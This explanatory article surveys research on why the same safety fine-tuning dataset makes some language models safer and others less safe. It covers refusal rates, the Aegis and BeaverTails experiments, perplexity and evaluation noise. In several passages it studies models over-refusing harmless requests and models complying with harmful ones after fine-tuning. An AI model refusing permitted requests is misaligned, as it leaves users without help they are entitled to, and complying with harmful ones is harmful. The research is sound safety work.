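# Why the same safety fine-tuning dataset affects different base models differently

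## How a safety dataset acts on a language model

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It uses a safety dataset, which is a collection of prompts with approved answers or ranked pairs of answers. The same examples, used with the same settings, can make one model safer, do little for a second and make a third less safe. Some developers apply the dataset to a base model, which has only been trained to predict text. Many other models have already been through rounds of tuning. In both cases, "starting model" means the model to which the dataset is applied.

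### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI was trained. The models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering. They are then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to increase the length of text they can handle.

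Midtraining here means training on ordinary documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning on conversations. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition, and counts text formatted as instructions among the usual ingredients of midtraining data. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Its developers still call the result a base model, so a model with that label may already have seen an assistant answering requests.

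The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. In a safety dataset, many of those answers are refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) includes a record whose prompt is a request for ways to make counterfeit money. The approved answer explains that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties. Such records usually put a stock refusal sentence before the explanation.

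Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a second answer to the same prompt, for instance one that gives advice on paper and ink. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Developers usually run DPO on a model that has already had SFT. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a controlled run with the small model OLMo 2 1B in which SFT starts from the midtrained model, DPO from the final SFT model, and reinforcement learning from the final DPO model. The data, methods, order of stages and settings make up a model's alignment recipe.

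### One record, two models

Write x for the prompt, y₁ to y_N for the tokens of the approved answer, and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The SFT loss on one record is the average negative log-probability of the approved answer:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Training lowers this number, averaged over all the records. The record supplies x and y, and the model supplies p.

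This example uses two invented models, A and B, and treats the approved refusal as a single token to simplify the arithmetic. On the counterfeiting prompt, A gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 before fine-tuning, and B gives it 0.01. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 for A and 4.605 for B, about 44 times as large.

The gradient of the loss sets the direction and strength of the adjustment to the model. A model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that SFT pushes the approved token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. The upward push is therefore 0.1 in A and 0.99 in B. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) also describes a stronger correction when the demonstrated token is less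 probable.

If refusing and complying were the only two options, and their scores could move freely, a small first step would change A and B by nearly the same amount, even though the push on B is about ten times as strong. The step would raise the probability of refusal, p, in proportion to p(1 − p)², which is 0.0090 for A and 0.0098 for B. B changes more than A later, because A has only 10 percentage points left to gain and B has 99.

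Scores cannot in fact move freely, since each of them depends on parameters that also serve every other prompt. Let u(θ) be the probability of an unsafe answer to some prompt outside the dataset. A training step of small size η changes it by roughly

−η · (∇u · ∇L)

where ∇u and ∇L are the gradients of the two quantities and the dot is their inner product. Both gradients depend on θ. When the inner product is positive the step makes the unsafe answer less likely, and when it is negative the step makes it more likely. The record alone does not settle the sign. This is a statement about what can happen, and it gives no idea of how often it does.

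DPO also depends on the starting model. Its loss usually depends on how much the probabilities of the two answers have changed relative to a frozen copy of that model. Before the first step they haven't changed, so the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69, for any model. The first step still differs between models because it follows the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which depend on θ.

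Real models differ in the probability they assign to a training answer. Li and colleagues measured the mean probability that models gave to the tokens of their training sets before any SFT. For mathematics it was 0.81 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. For medical reasoning it was around 0.5, and for a kind of text puzzle that the models had probably not been trained on, around 0.01. The standard loss pushes strongly on improbable tokens, which helped on the puzzles but hurt on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% across five mathematics tests when trained with a loss that gave less weight to those tokens, against 22.7% with the standard loss. None of these data concern safety, but safety SFT uses the same standard loss.

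### Interaction and crossover interaction

The phrase "affects two models differently" has more than one meaning, and a small table of invented numbers helps separate them. Each entry is a harmful score, the percentage of a model's answers to test prompts that a judge marks as unsafe, so lower is better.

| | Without the dataset | With the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 40 | 20 |
| Model D | 10 | 5 |

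The dataset lowers the score by 20 points in C, from 40 to 20, and by 5 points in D, from 10 to 5. Statisticians call this difference in effect between starting models an interaction. But the score halves in both models, so the effects are identical on a logarithmic scale and the interaction disappears. Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on whether the effect is measured in points or ratios, and that choice matters a great deal for a model whose score starts close to zero.

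If the last entry were 15 instead of 5, the dataset would help C and harm D, which is called a crossover interaction. Rescaling the scores, for example with logarithms or odds, would not change this as long as larger scores stay larger. Opposite effects are therefore much stronger evidence than effects of different sizes that a dataset does something different in two models.

Such crossovers also occur outside safety. In the mathematics experiments of Li and colleagues, ordinary SFT on a shared source of problems raised LLaMA-3.1-8B from 1.3% to 5.8% on the AMC 2023 contest problems, and DeepSeekMath-7B from 2.3% to 10.6%. Two Qwen2.5-Math models, which started with much higher scores, fell on the same test, the smaller from 18.0% to 17.0% and the larger from 24.7% to 22.5%. All four models improved on average across the five tests, so the crossover occurred only on particular tests.

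Kim and Kim trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on the same 256 safety records, mixed with 1,024 general instructions, under identical settings. When each approved answer began with a stock refusal, the trained Llama and Mistral models each complied with 2% or fewer of the plainly harmful requests. They differed more on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama answered 39% of these requests in XSTest-Safe and 41% in OKTest, while Mistral answered 49% and 55%. These final scores can't establish that the dataset affected the two models differently, because the models may have differed by as much before training. Establishing that requires comparing how much each model's scores changed during training.

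Kim and Kim's experiment allows one such comparison, between two versions of the dataset. Removing the stock refusal and keeping the explanation raised the share of XSTest-Safe requests answered by 32 points in Llama and 26 in Mistral. On OKTest, the gains were 19 and 22 points. Both models gained each time, but which gained more depended on the test. With the same edit, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 6 points in Llama and rose by about 4 in Mistral. Taken at face value, the edit had opposite effects on the two models. Kim and Kim see only slight variation with no consistent pattern across their six capability tests. That seems the safer reading, because such a reversal is weak evidence until repeated runs reproduce it.

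### Base models do not start from the same place

Earlier work found that some base models already refuse harmful requests, so a safety dataset does not always teach refusal from scratch. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) followed up on this finding by giving 100 harmful prompts to three versions of Llama 3.1 8B and counting the replies that began with phrases such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The base model refused 21% of the time, a version with SFT on a public instruction dataset refused 99%, and Meta's own fully tuned version refused 98%. On harmless prompts, none of the three refused more than 1% of the time.

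Base models differ in how often they refuse harmful requests before any safety fine-tuning. When *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to base checkpoints, a Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in an OLMo base checkpoint, while every later checkpoint, from SFT onwards, refused nearly all the test prompts. A dataset that brought every model to 99% refusal would raise the Qwen model's refusal rate by only 1.5 percentage points, but the OLMo model's by much more.

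These percentages are rough, and figures from different experiments are not directly comparable because the prompts and the templates around them differ. A tuned model comes with an official template that marks where the user's text ends and the reply begins, but a base model often has none, so the experimenter has to write one. Du and colleagues wrote a separate template for each base model, aiming for the best output quality. The one for Llama labelled the request as the user's and left the assistant's line blank for the model to complete. Counting refusal phrases can also mislead, because a nonsensical reply counts as "no refusal" even though it helps nobody do harm. A base model can therefore have a low refusal rate without having a high harmful score.

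The opening words of a reply can change how readily a model refuses, as Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) show in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They supplied the first few tokens of the answer and let the base version of Olmo-3-7B continue, without changing its parameters. When the answer began with an apology, the model tended to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. "Okay" made it refuse less and give more harmful answers. The same word after a paragraph break produced more selective refusals, closer to those of the tuned versions of the model. Wang and colleagues link these differences to kinds of text in the training data. The evidence for this link is correlational for safety, but they tested it by intervention for mathematical reasoning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a midtraining mix, then trained one model on the original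 mix and one on the edited mix, both from the same checkpoint. When every reply had to open with "Chicken", the model trained on the original mix scored 2.4% on a mathematics test and the one trained on the edited mix scored 37.2%. A word's effect on a model depends on the documents in which it appeared in the model's training data, and this applies to the words in a safety dataset's stock refusals.

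Fine-tuning might strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse, or it might add a new one alongside it. Du and colleagues looked for this tendency in the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones and called the result the refusal direction. Removing the tuned Llama's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's direction left them at 95%, so most of the tuned model's refusals depend on a direction that the base model did not have. Removing the base direction also had little effect on the tuned Gemma-2-9B, where refusals fell from 98% to 87%. In the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B, though, it cut refusals from 85% to 13%. Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction transfers poorly in every family. The Qwen result does not fit that conclusion well, and suggests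 that tuning there reused more of what the model had learned in pretraining. Each developer used its own alignment recipe, so the difference may come from the recipes as well as from the base models.

Safety training seems to change a model only slightly, however it works. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* examined SFT, DPO and a method for removing unwanted behaviour, using artificial data that separates a task (such as "design") from its object (such as "a cycle" or "a bomb"). All three methods made minimal changes to the model's weights, and these changes separated unsafe inputs from safe ones. A change this small depends heavily on the distinctions the model could already make.

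Several properties of the starting model could therefore change a dataset's effect. The model may or may not have learned the facts that an approved answer asserts, or be able to identify what a request is for. The pretraining corpus could matter both for what it contains and for how probable it makes the wording of the approved answers. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. Size may also matter, and so may earlier tuning, which is why Kim and Kim chose base models over instruction-tuned ones. Released models such as Llama and Mistral differ in both corpus and training history, so comparing two of them cannot show which difference caused the result. Separating the causes takes experiments that change one property and hold the others constant.

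## Two public safety datasets mixed into the training of four models

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, mixed two public safety datasets into the training of four models and compared each result with a run without the safety data. Developers often fine-tune a released model on an ordinary task such as school mathematics, and this can weaken its safety training even when the task data are harmless. A common remedy is to mix safety data into the task data. Few model developers publish the data they used for the original safety training, so users turn to public datasets.

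### The experiment

Fang and colleagues started with four models that had already been fine-tuned, rather than base models: OLMo2 7B after SFT and the instruction-tuned releases of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B (version 0.3). They gave each model further SFT on one of five tasks: GSM8K or MATH (mathematics problems), HellaSwag (choosing the best ending to a sentence), WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a blank), or MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). In the runs with safety data, roughly 700 to 1,000 safety records replaced 10% of the task examples, so the total stayed the same, at between 7,168 and 10,240 examples depending on the task. They ran each combination three times.

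The trained models then answered prompts from the test sets of four safety datasets, and an open classifier called WildGuard marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the harmful scores for the two public datasets, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, averaged over the five tasks. The changes are relative to the run on task data alone.

| Starting model | No safety data | With Aegis | Change | With BeaverTails | Change |
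|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95 | 2.53 | +1.58 | 14.01 | +13.06 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 3.62 | −2.66 | 31.60 | +25.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 11.78 | −4.63 | 42.21 | +25.80 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 12.81 | −32.73 | 43.42 | −2.12 |

Whether each dataset made a model more or less safe depended on the model, a pattern called a crossover interaction. Aegis made three models safer and OLMo2 less safe, and these directions held on all five tasks. BeaverTails made three models much less safe on every task but made Mistral slightly safer on average.

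Before any of this training, the four models had harmful scores of 0.60, 3.73, 12.39 and 37.25, in the order of the table. Training on the tasks alone raised all four. The run without safety data is the right comparison for isolating a dataset's effect, but a developer may only want to know whether the finished model is less safe than the original. Measured from the original scores, Aegis left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 about where they began, and only Mistral became much safer. With BeaverTails, all four models ended less safe than they began, so there is no crossover on this measure. Mistral ended about 6 points worse, which means BeaverTails only reduced the increase caused by training on the tasks.

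### What the two datasets contain

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* from prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe behaviour. They had Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, write several answers to each prompt, and crowdworkers labelled each question-answer pair as a whole as safe or unsafe. In the larger of the two releases, 55% of the pairs are unsafe. Fang and colleagues removed empty answers and answers labelled unsafe from both datasets, according to their appendix. The BeaverTails answers that did so much harm to OLMo2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had therefore been labelled safe.

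Some of those labels may be wrong. Annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and equally common on safe and unsafe pairs, each annotator would be wrong about 10% of the time. About 13% of the pairs that a single annotator marked safe would then be unsafe, or roughly 90 to 130 records in each training run. This rough estimate is probably too high, because pairs in the larger release have 3.34 annotations on average and many disagreements are about borderline cases.

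A pair is labeled safe if it is "risk-neutral" in all 14 categories of harm, so a response can qualify by answering a provocative question harmlessly instead of refusing. SFT on such answers makes a model more likely to respond directly to provocative prompts, and a model that used to refuse them may stop doing so. Mistral already complied with many of these prompts, so it had fewer refusals to lose. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined part of BeaverTails under other safety policies and found that most label changes came from differences in definition. A smaller share involved answers that most policies would treat as unsafe, such as a disclaimer followed by instructions.

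Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built Aegis, described in *Aegis2.0*, to train guard models, which are classifiers that check prompts and answers for unsafe content. They generated answers with Mistral-7B-v0.1, an older model that complied with many harmful requests. This left too few refusals, so they had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, write 5,200 more, using strategies such as explaining the consequences or offering a different kind of help. These refusals make up 30% of the 17,368 prompt-answer pairs, and presumably a larger share once the unsafe answers are removed. That is a plausible reason for the gap between the datasets, but Fang and colleagues did not test it, for example by training on only the refusals in each.

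### Whether a dataset pulls every model to its own level

A simple explanation for both crossovers would be that SFT pulls every model towards the safety level of the dataset's approved answers. Models safer than that level would get worse, and less safe ones would get better. If so, a model's harmful score without safety data is the only fact about the model needed to predict the direction of the change.

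With Aegis, OLMo2 rose to 2.53 and Llama 3 fell to 3.62, so if no model overshoots, the dataset's level must lie between those figures. If it is 3, OLMo2 moved 77% of the way to that level, Llama 3 81%, Mistral 77% and Qwen2.5 only 35%. Under the same assumption, the level for BeaverTails must lie between 42.21 and 43.42. If it is 43, OLMo2 moved 31% of the way, Llama 3 69%, Qwen2.5 97% and Mistral 83%.

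The account matches the direction of change in all eight cases, but this is weak support because the two levels were derived from the same results. The account was also unlikely to be wrong about OLMo2 and Aegis, since a model that starts at 0.95 can hardly improve. A bigger problem is that, of the four models, Qwen2.5 moved the furthest towards the BeaverTails level and the least far towards the Aegis level. Something besides the initial score must therefore affect how strongly each dataset acts on each model.

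### The same datasets under harsher training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, used the same two datasets with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an earlier Mistral 7B (version 0.2). They trained on seven tasks, the five above plus translation and programming, and mixed in only one safety record for every 100 task records. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 100 times the highest rate in GR-SAP, and they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They also used different test prompts and a different classifier as judge, so only the directions of the changes, not the scores, are comparable with those above.

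| Safety data | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |
| Aegis, random records | 7.50 | 13.77 | 37.77 |
| BeaverTails, random records | 59.23 | 50.08 | 88.31 |
| BeaverTails, refusals only | 27.89 | 22.65 | 71.72 |

With randomly chosen records, neither dataset produced a crossover in the averages. Aegis helped all three models, but these did not include OLMo2, the model it had harmed. BeaverTails harmed all three, including Mistral, which was already very unsafe. If BeaverTails pulls models toward a level specific to that dataset, that level would have to be above 88 on these prompts. Zhang and colleagues do not describe removing answers labelled unsafe, so their random samples may have included many. This could explain why so few records did so much damage.

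The last row comes from a baseline method that kept only refusals of harmful requests and balanced them across types of harm. The crossover returns in this row. The refusals raised the scores of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 by 7.65 and 3.59 points and lowered Mistral's by 7.03, so the two safer models became less safe and the unsafe one became safer, as the pull account predicts. A second way of choosing refusals gave the same pattern.

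Other results in the table suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had nearly equal scores without safety data, yet Aegis lowered Llama 3's by 12.74 points and Qwen2.5's by 5.29. The effect also depended on the task. BeaverTails raised Llama 3's score from 16.47 to 79.18 when the task was WinoGrande, but left it at about 14 when the task was translation. Aegis lowered Qwen2.5's score on five of the seven tasks but raised it from 17.51 to 27.07 on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviations for these scores, so some of the differences between individual tasks could be noise.

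Their own method assumes that a safety record is useful to the extent that it supplies something the model lacks. They first tested this by dividing harmful Aegis prompts into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely. They replaced every approved answer with the same refusal sentence, so that only the prompts differed. All three models had lower harmful scores after training on the prompts they had answered unsafely than after training on those they already refused. This fits with SFT having a weaker effect on refusals that a model is already likely to give. It also means that a fixed dataset holds more useful records for some models than for others.

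The full method, DataRx, compares the approved answer in each record with the model's own answer to the same prompt. It measures how much each answer resembles a refusal in the model's internal activity, then picks the records with the largest gap. Records chosen this way from BeaverTails brought the average scores down to 13.70 for Llama 3, 12.29 for Qwen2.5 and 62.43 for Mistral, all below the runs without safety data, so BeaverTails does contain records that help each of these models. Low-ranked records can do harm. For example, one pairs a question about how to slip an insect into someone's food with an approved answer that begins to give advice, although the model itself refused.

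### Safety data that each model wrote itself

Fang and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which each model generates its own safety data. For each of 38 topics, such as theft or self-harm, they told the model that it had refused a request on that topic and asked it to repeat the request. They also supplied the opening words of its reply, so that it continued by writing a request. After filtering out odd, duplicate and irrelevant requests, they had the model answer the rest. When WildGuard marked an answer as unsafe, they told the model that the request was harmful and had it write a refusal instead. They took as many as half of the safety records from these corrected cases, although such cases usually made up less than 10% of the data.

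Every model had a lower average harmful score when trained with the safety data than without it. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.50 for OLMo2, from 6.28 to 0.58 for Llama 3, from 16.41 to 10.70 for Qwen2.5 and from 45.54 to 13.68 for Mistral. Each model had its own dataset, so these results cannot show how one dataset affects different models. But they are evidence that safety data need not make a model as safe as OLMo2 less safe.

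Most of the improvement in Llama 3 came from correcting its unsafe answers. Training on its own answers without any filtering or correction gave a score of 5.91, barely below the 6.28 without safety data. Dropping the unsafe answers gave 4.99, and replacing them with refusals gave 0.58. In OLMo2 the same three versions gave 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50. WildGuard both selected the answers for correction and scored the finished models, so any mistakes it makes consistently would favour the self-generated data in the comparison with Aegis and BeaverTails.

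More safety data did not always help. Llama 3's score on prompts from WildJailbreak, one of the four test sets, worsened from 0.86 to 8.07 when the share of self-generated safety records in its GSM8K training rose from 10% to 30%. The figures for Aegis and BeaverTails all come from a 10% share, and other shares might have different or even opposite effects.

OLMo2's developers publish its training data, so Fang and colleagues could also mix in the safety records from its original SFT. The average score was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for self-generated data, a difference of one answer in a thousand. The original records come from CoCoNot, WildGuard and WildJailbreak. WildGuard and WildJailbreak also supplied two of the four test sets, so OLMo2 had trained on prompts resembling many of those in the test. Its very low scores may therefore make it look safer than it is on other prompts.

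The argument for self-generated data has a mathematical part. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence between the original and the generated data splits into two terms:

D(original data ‖ generated data) = D(original prompts ‖ generated prompts) + average of D(original answers ‖ model's answers)

The average is over the original prompts. Fang and colleagues argue that both terms are small. They say the second is small because the model's earlier training had already brought its answers close to the original ones. They checked the resemblance with MAUVE, a 0-to-1 score of how similar two collections of text are, using OLMo2's original safety data as the reference.

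| Dataset | Similarity of prompts | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.316 | 0.219 |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 |
| Self-generated | 0.455 | 0.646 |

The self-generated data are clearly the closest, but their prompts score 0.455, well below 1, which gives only limited support to the claim that the first term is small. Similarity also does not explain the difference between the two public datasets. BeaverTails answers are slightly more similar to OLMo2's original safety answers than Aegis answers are, yet BeaverTails raised OLMo2's harmful score by about eight times as much. A general measure of similarity can miss whether the answers refuse, which matters most here.

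### How much could be chance

Two training runs on identical data rarely produce identical models, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and the initial values of any added parameters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project unrelated to safety, repeated its training with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

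Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation for safety in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which they describe as instruction-tuned, although their links lead to the base versions. They used two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, which contain no safety questions and so were not meant to improve or damage safety. The study used five seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, producing 150 checkpoints. Models were scored by the share of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that they fulfilled.

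Fine-tuning raised this share in every combination of model and dataset, but by different amounts from run to run. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. This 9-point gap is larger than the effect of Aegis on OLMo2, Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 in the GR-SAP experiment, but it shouldn't be applied directly to those results because a score near 1% has much less room to vary than one near 80%.

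Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score of the fine-tuned Llama models but made no discernible difference to the Mistral ones. The ranges for Llama overlapped enough that a researcher using a single seed could have reached the opposite conclusion. Fang and colleagues generated their answers at temperature 0, which keeps randomness out of the answers but leaves open whether the four models would compare the same way at the settings people normally use.

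Whether fine-tuning makes a model safer or less safe can even depend on the test prompts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up from the same Canadian research council. The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on ordinary tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from several sources. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of plainly harmful BeaverTails prompts. Averaging over several test sets, as GR-SAP does, can hide such disagreements.

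Automatic judges also introduce errors. Training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions led some of the Qwen models to answer safety prompts with a single letter or word, and the safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Qwen-3-4B's harmful score rose from 27% to 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such jumps to the models becoming less coherent rather than less safe.

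The same fault probably did not affect the scores in GR-SAP, although three of its five tasks also call for a single-letter answer. One-letter replies mistaken for harmful ones would have raised the scores after these multiple-choice tasks, but in the runs without safety data, all four models had slightly lower average harmful scores after them than after the two mathematics tasks. The choice of judge still affects the size of the scores. Before training, Mistral's harmful score was 37.25 according to WildGuard and 23.60 according to Llama Guard 3, although both judges ranked the four models in the same order.

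### Which differences in the GR-SAP results hold up

Fang and colleagues report standard deviations over their three runs, which can be used to estimate the uncertainty of each change. For each model and dataset, they also give the mean of the five tasks' standard deviations. This mean is a cautious estimate of the standard deviation of the overall average. The two are equal only if the scores on all five tasks rise and fall together from run to run; otherwise the mean is larger. If the mean is s₁ for the runs with the dataset and s₀ for the runs without it, the standard error of the change is √((s₁² + s₀²)/3).

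| Starting model | Change with Aegis | Change with BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | +1.58 ± 0.23 | +13.06 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | −2.66 ± 1.19 | +25.32 ± 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 | −4.63 ± 1.72 | +25.80 ± 1.27 |
| Mistral | −32.73 ± 1.79 | −2.12 ± 1.20 |

With only three runs on each side, a change needs to be about three to four times its standard error to be convincing. The three large increases with BeaverTails easily meet this threshold, as does Mistral's improvement with Aegis. OLMo2's increase with Aegis also meets it, because its scores hardly varied between runs. Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's gains with Aegis and Mistral's small gain with BeaverTails fall short. All three would meet the threshold if the scores on different tasks varied independently, so they are uncertain rather than refuted. Much of the uncertainty appeared when the safety data were added. Qwen2.5's average standard deviation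 was 0.21 without them and 2.98 with Aegis, perhaps because each run drew different records.

The BeaverTails crossover depends entirely on Mistral becoming safer, which happened on two tasks. Its harmful score fell by 6.41 points on GSM8K and 5.77 on WinoGrande, while the changes on the other three tasks were within the noise and two of them were increases. Something also went wrong in the WinoGrande runs. Mistral's accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 17 points, which would fit two runs near 80% and one near 50%, the level of guessing. The more cautious conclusion is that BeaverTails made three models much less safe and changed the fourth very little. The interaction is still strong, whether measured in points or ratios.

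The Aegis crossover is better supported because it depends only on the increase in OLMo2 and the large drop in Mistral, both of which appeared on every task. But the increase is small, about 16 more unsafe answers per thousand. Fang and colleagues compared their two judges only on the starting models, so they didn't check whether training on Aegis changed OLMo2's style in a way that made WildGuard wrongly flag more of its answers as unsafe. If it did, the real increase could be smaller or absent.

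## How well the training text matches what the model would write

The initial harmful scores in the GR-SAP experiment could not explain why Qwen2.5 moved so far towards the BeaverTails level and so little towards the Aegis level. The effect of fine-tuning might also depend on how closely a dataset's answers resemble what the starting model would have written. Researchers usually measure this with perplexity.

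### Perplexity

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the SFT loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. The perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token in the answer a probability of 1, and 10 if it gives each one a probability of 1/10, as if picking at random from ten tokens.

Suppose an approved answer has four tokens. Model E gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Model F gives the first token a probability of only 0.02 and the rest the same probabilities as E. The perplexity is 1 divided by the fourth root of the product of the probabilities, which is 1.33 for E and 2.96 for F. The difference in the first token more than doubles the perplexity here, but it would raise the perplexity of a 400-token answer by less than 1%. A long answer can therefore have a low perplexity even if the model gives a few crucial words very low probabilities.

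Models also divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes comparisons of perplexity between models rough.

### The 1,070-model study

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran SFT 1,070 times on 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used ten datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks such as reading comprehension, and varied the training method, the amount of data and the number of passes through it. Their main results cover ten of the models, each trained on 1,000 examples from each dataset and tested on 12 benchmarks. The study used no safety datasets, and none of its benchmarks tested whether a model refuses harmful requests.

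For many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model produced larger gains. Perplexity predicted the gains better than text length or similarity in meaning to the benchmark, which had a correlation of only 0.11 with the gains. But the ten datasets differed in many other ways, including quality, and the study did not vary perplexity while holding those fixed.

Models from the same family responded alike. The Llama family included Llama 3 and two versions that other groups had pretrained further on Chinese or Japanese text. The main language of a model's pretraining made little difference. The similarity within families may come from shared pretraining, but models in a family also share an architecture, which could explain it too.

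Harada and colleagues then looked for patterns in the gains using principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a smaller number of combined ones, called components. About five components explained over 90% of the variance, which they take as evidence that the datasets affect different models in similar ways. With 12 benchmarks there could be at most 12 components, so the result may partly reflect benchmarks that rise and fall together, such as the two for mathematics. The generally high correlations between models are more direct evidence.

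Relationships between benchmarks were significantly more consistent across models than relationships between datasets. Two datasets could complement each other in one model and be neutral or even conflict in another. Still, the models had enough in common that a developer who knew how a dataset had affected nine of them could probably make a fair guess about the tenth, at least for skills like these.

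### Safety answers that a model finds likely

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) measured how well safety training data matches what the model would write. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and then on 10,000 more harmless instructions to see how much of the safety behavior remained. In some runs, the answers to the harmful instructions were stock refusals. In others, they were explanations of why the request was harmful, written by the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

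Llama-3-8B assigned very low probability to stock refusals. On four harmful prompts, its loss was 6.74 for a stock refusal and 1.23 for natural answers written for each prompt, or perplexities of about 850 and 3.4. An unrelated fixed sentence had a loss of 7.09. In training, the model learned stock refusals about as fast as an unrelated sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that it learns both as fixed strings with little connection to the request, and that later training easily overwrites them.

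The harmful scores in the table count answers that a judge rated 3 or higher on a five-point scale of harm. The perplexity values are for the original base model, measured on the answers that the model gave after safety training.

| Base model | Approved answers | Perplexity | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 5.4 | 49.3 | 74.8 |
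| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanations | 2.5 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 30.0 | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Explanations | 2.8 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 38.4 | 41.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Explanations | 3.6 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

Explanations left every model safer than stock refusals did at both stages, but they did not always make that safety last longer. Qwen2.5's score rose by 29.9 points during further training after explanations and by 25.5 after stock refusals, so the final advantage of explanations in that model came entirely from the first stage. Only Llama 3 kept clearly more of its safety with explanations.

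Across all the kinds of answers tested, higher perplexity correlated with a greater loss of safety, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67 within each model. Lowering perplexity below about 3 brought no proportional benefit. When the three models were pooled, the correlation fell to 0.28, which accounts for only 8% of the variance. Each model had a different set of harmful prompts, so the pooled figure mixes differences between models with differences between datasets. Perplexity may therefore help a developer choose between versions of a dataset for one model, but this is weak evidence that it predicts which models a dataset will help.

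A poor match can harm a model's other abilities more than its safety. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B, a model already tuned to reason at length before answering, rewrite the answers in three safety datasets in its own words. Training on the original datasets cut its average accuracy on reasoning tests from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, while training on the rewritten ones cut it to between 42.3% and 48.7%. The share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to at least 96% with every dataset, original or rewritten.

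When training changed just a small set of added parameters, the safety data seemed to work only if it matched what the model would write. One dataset left the share of safe answers at 38.3% in its original form and raised it to 98.7% when rewritten. However, the scores for the original form exactly equal those of the untrained model on all three safety tests, so a failed run or a copying error is possible.

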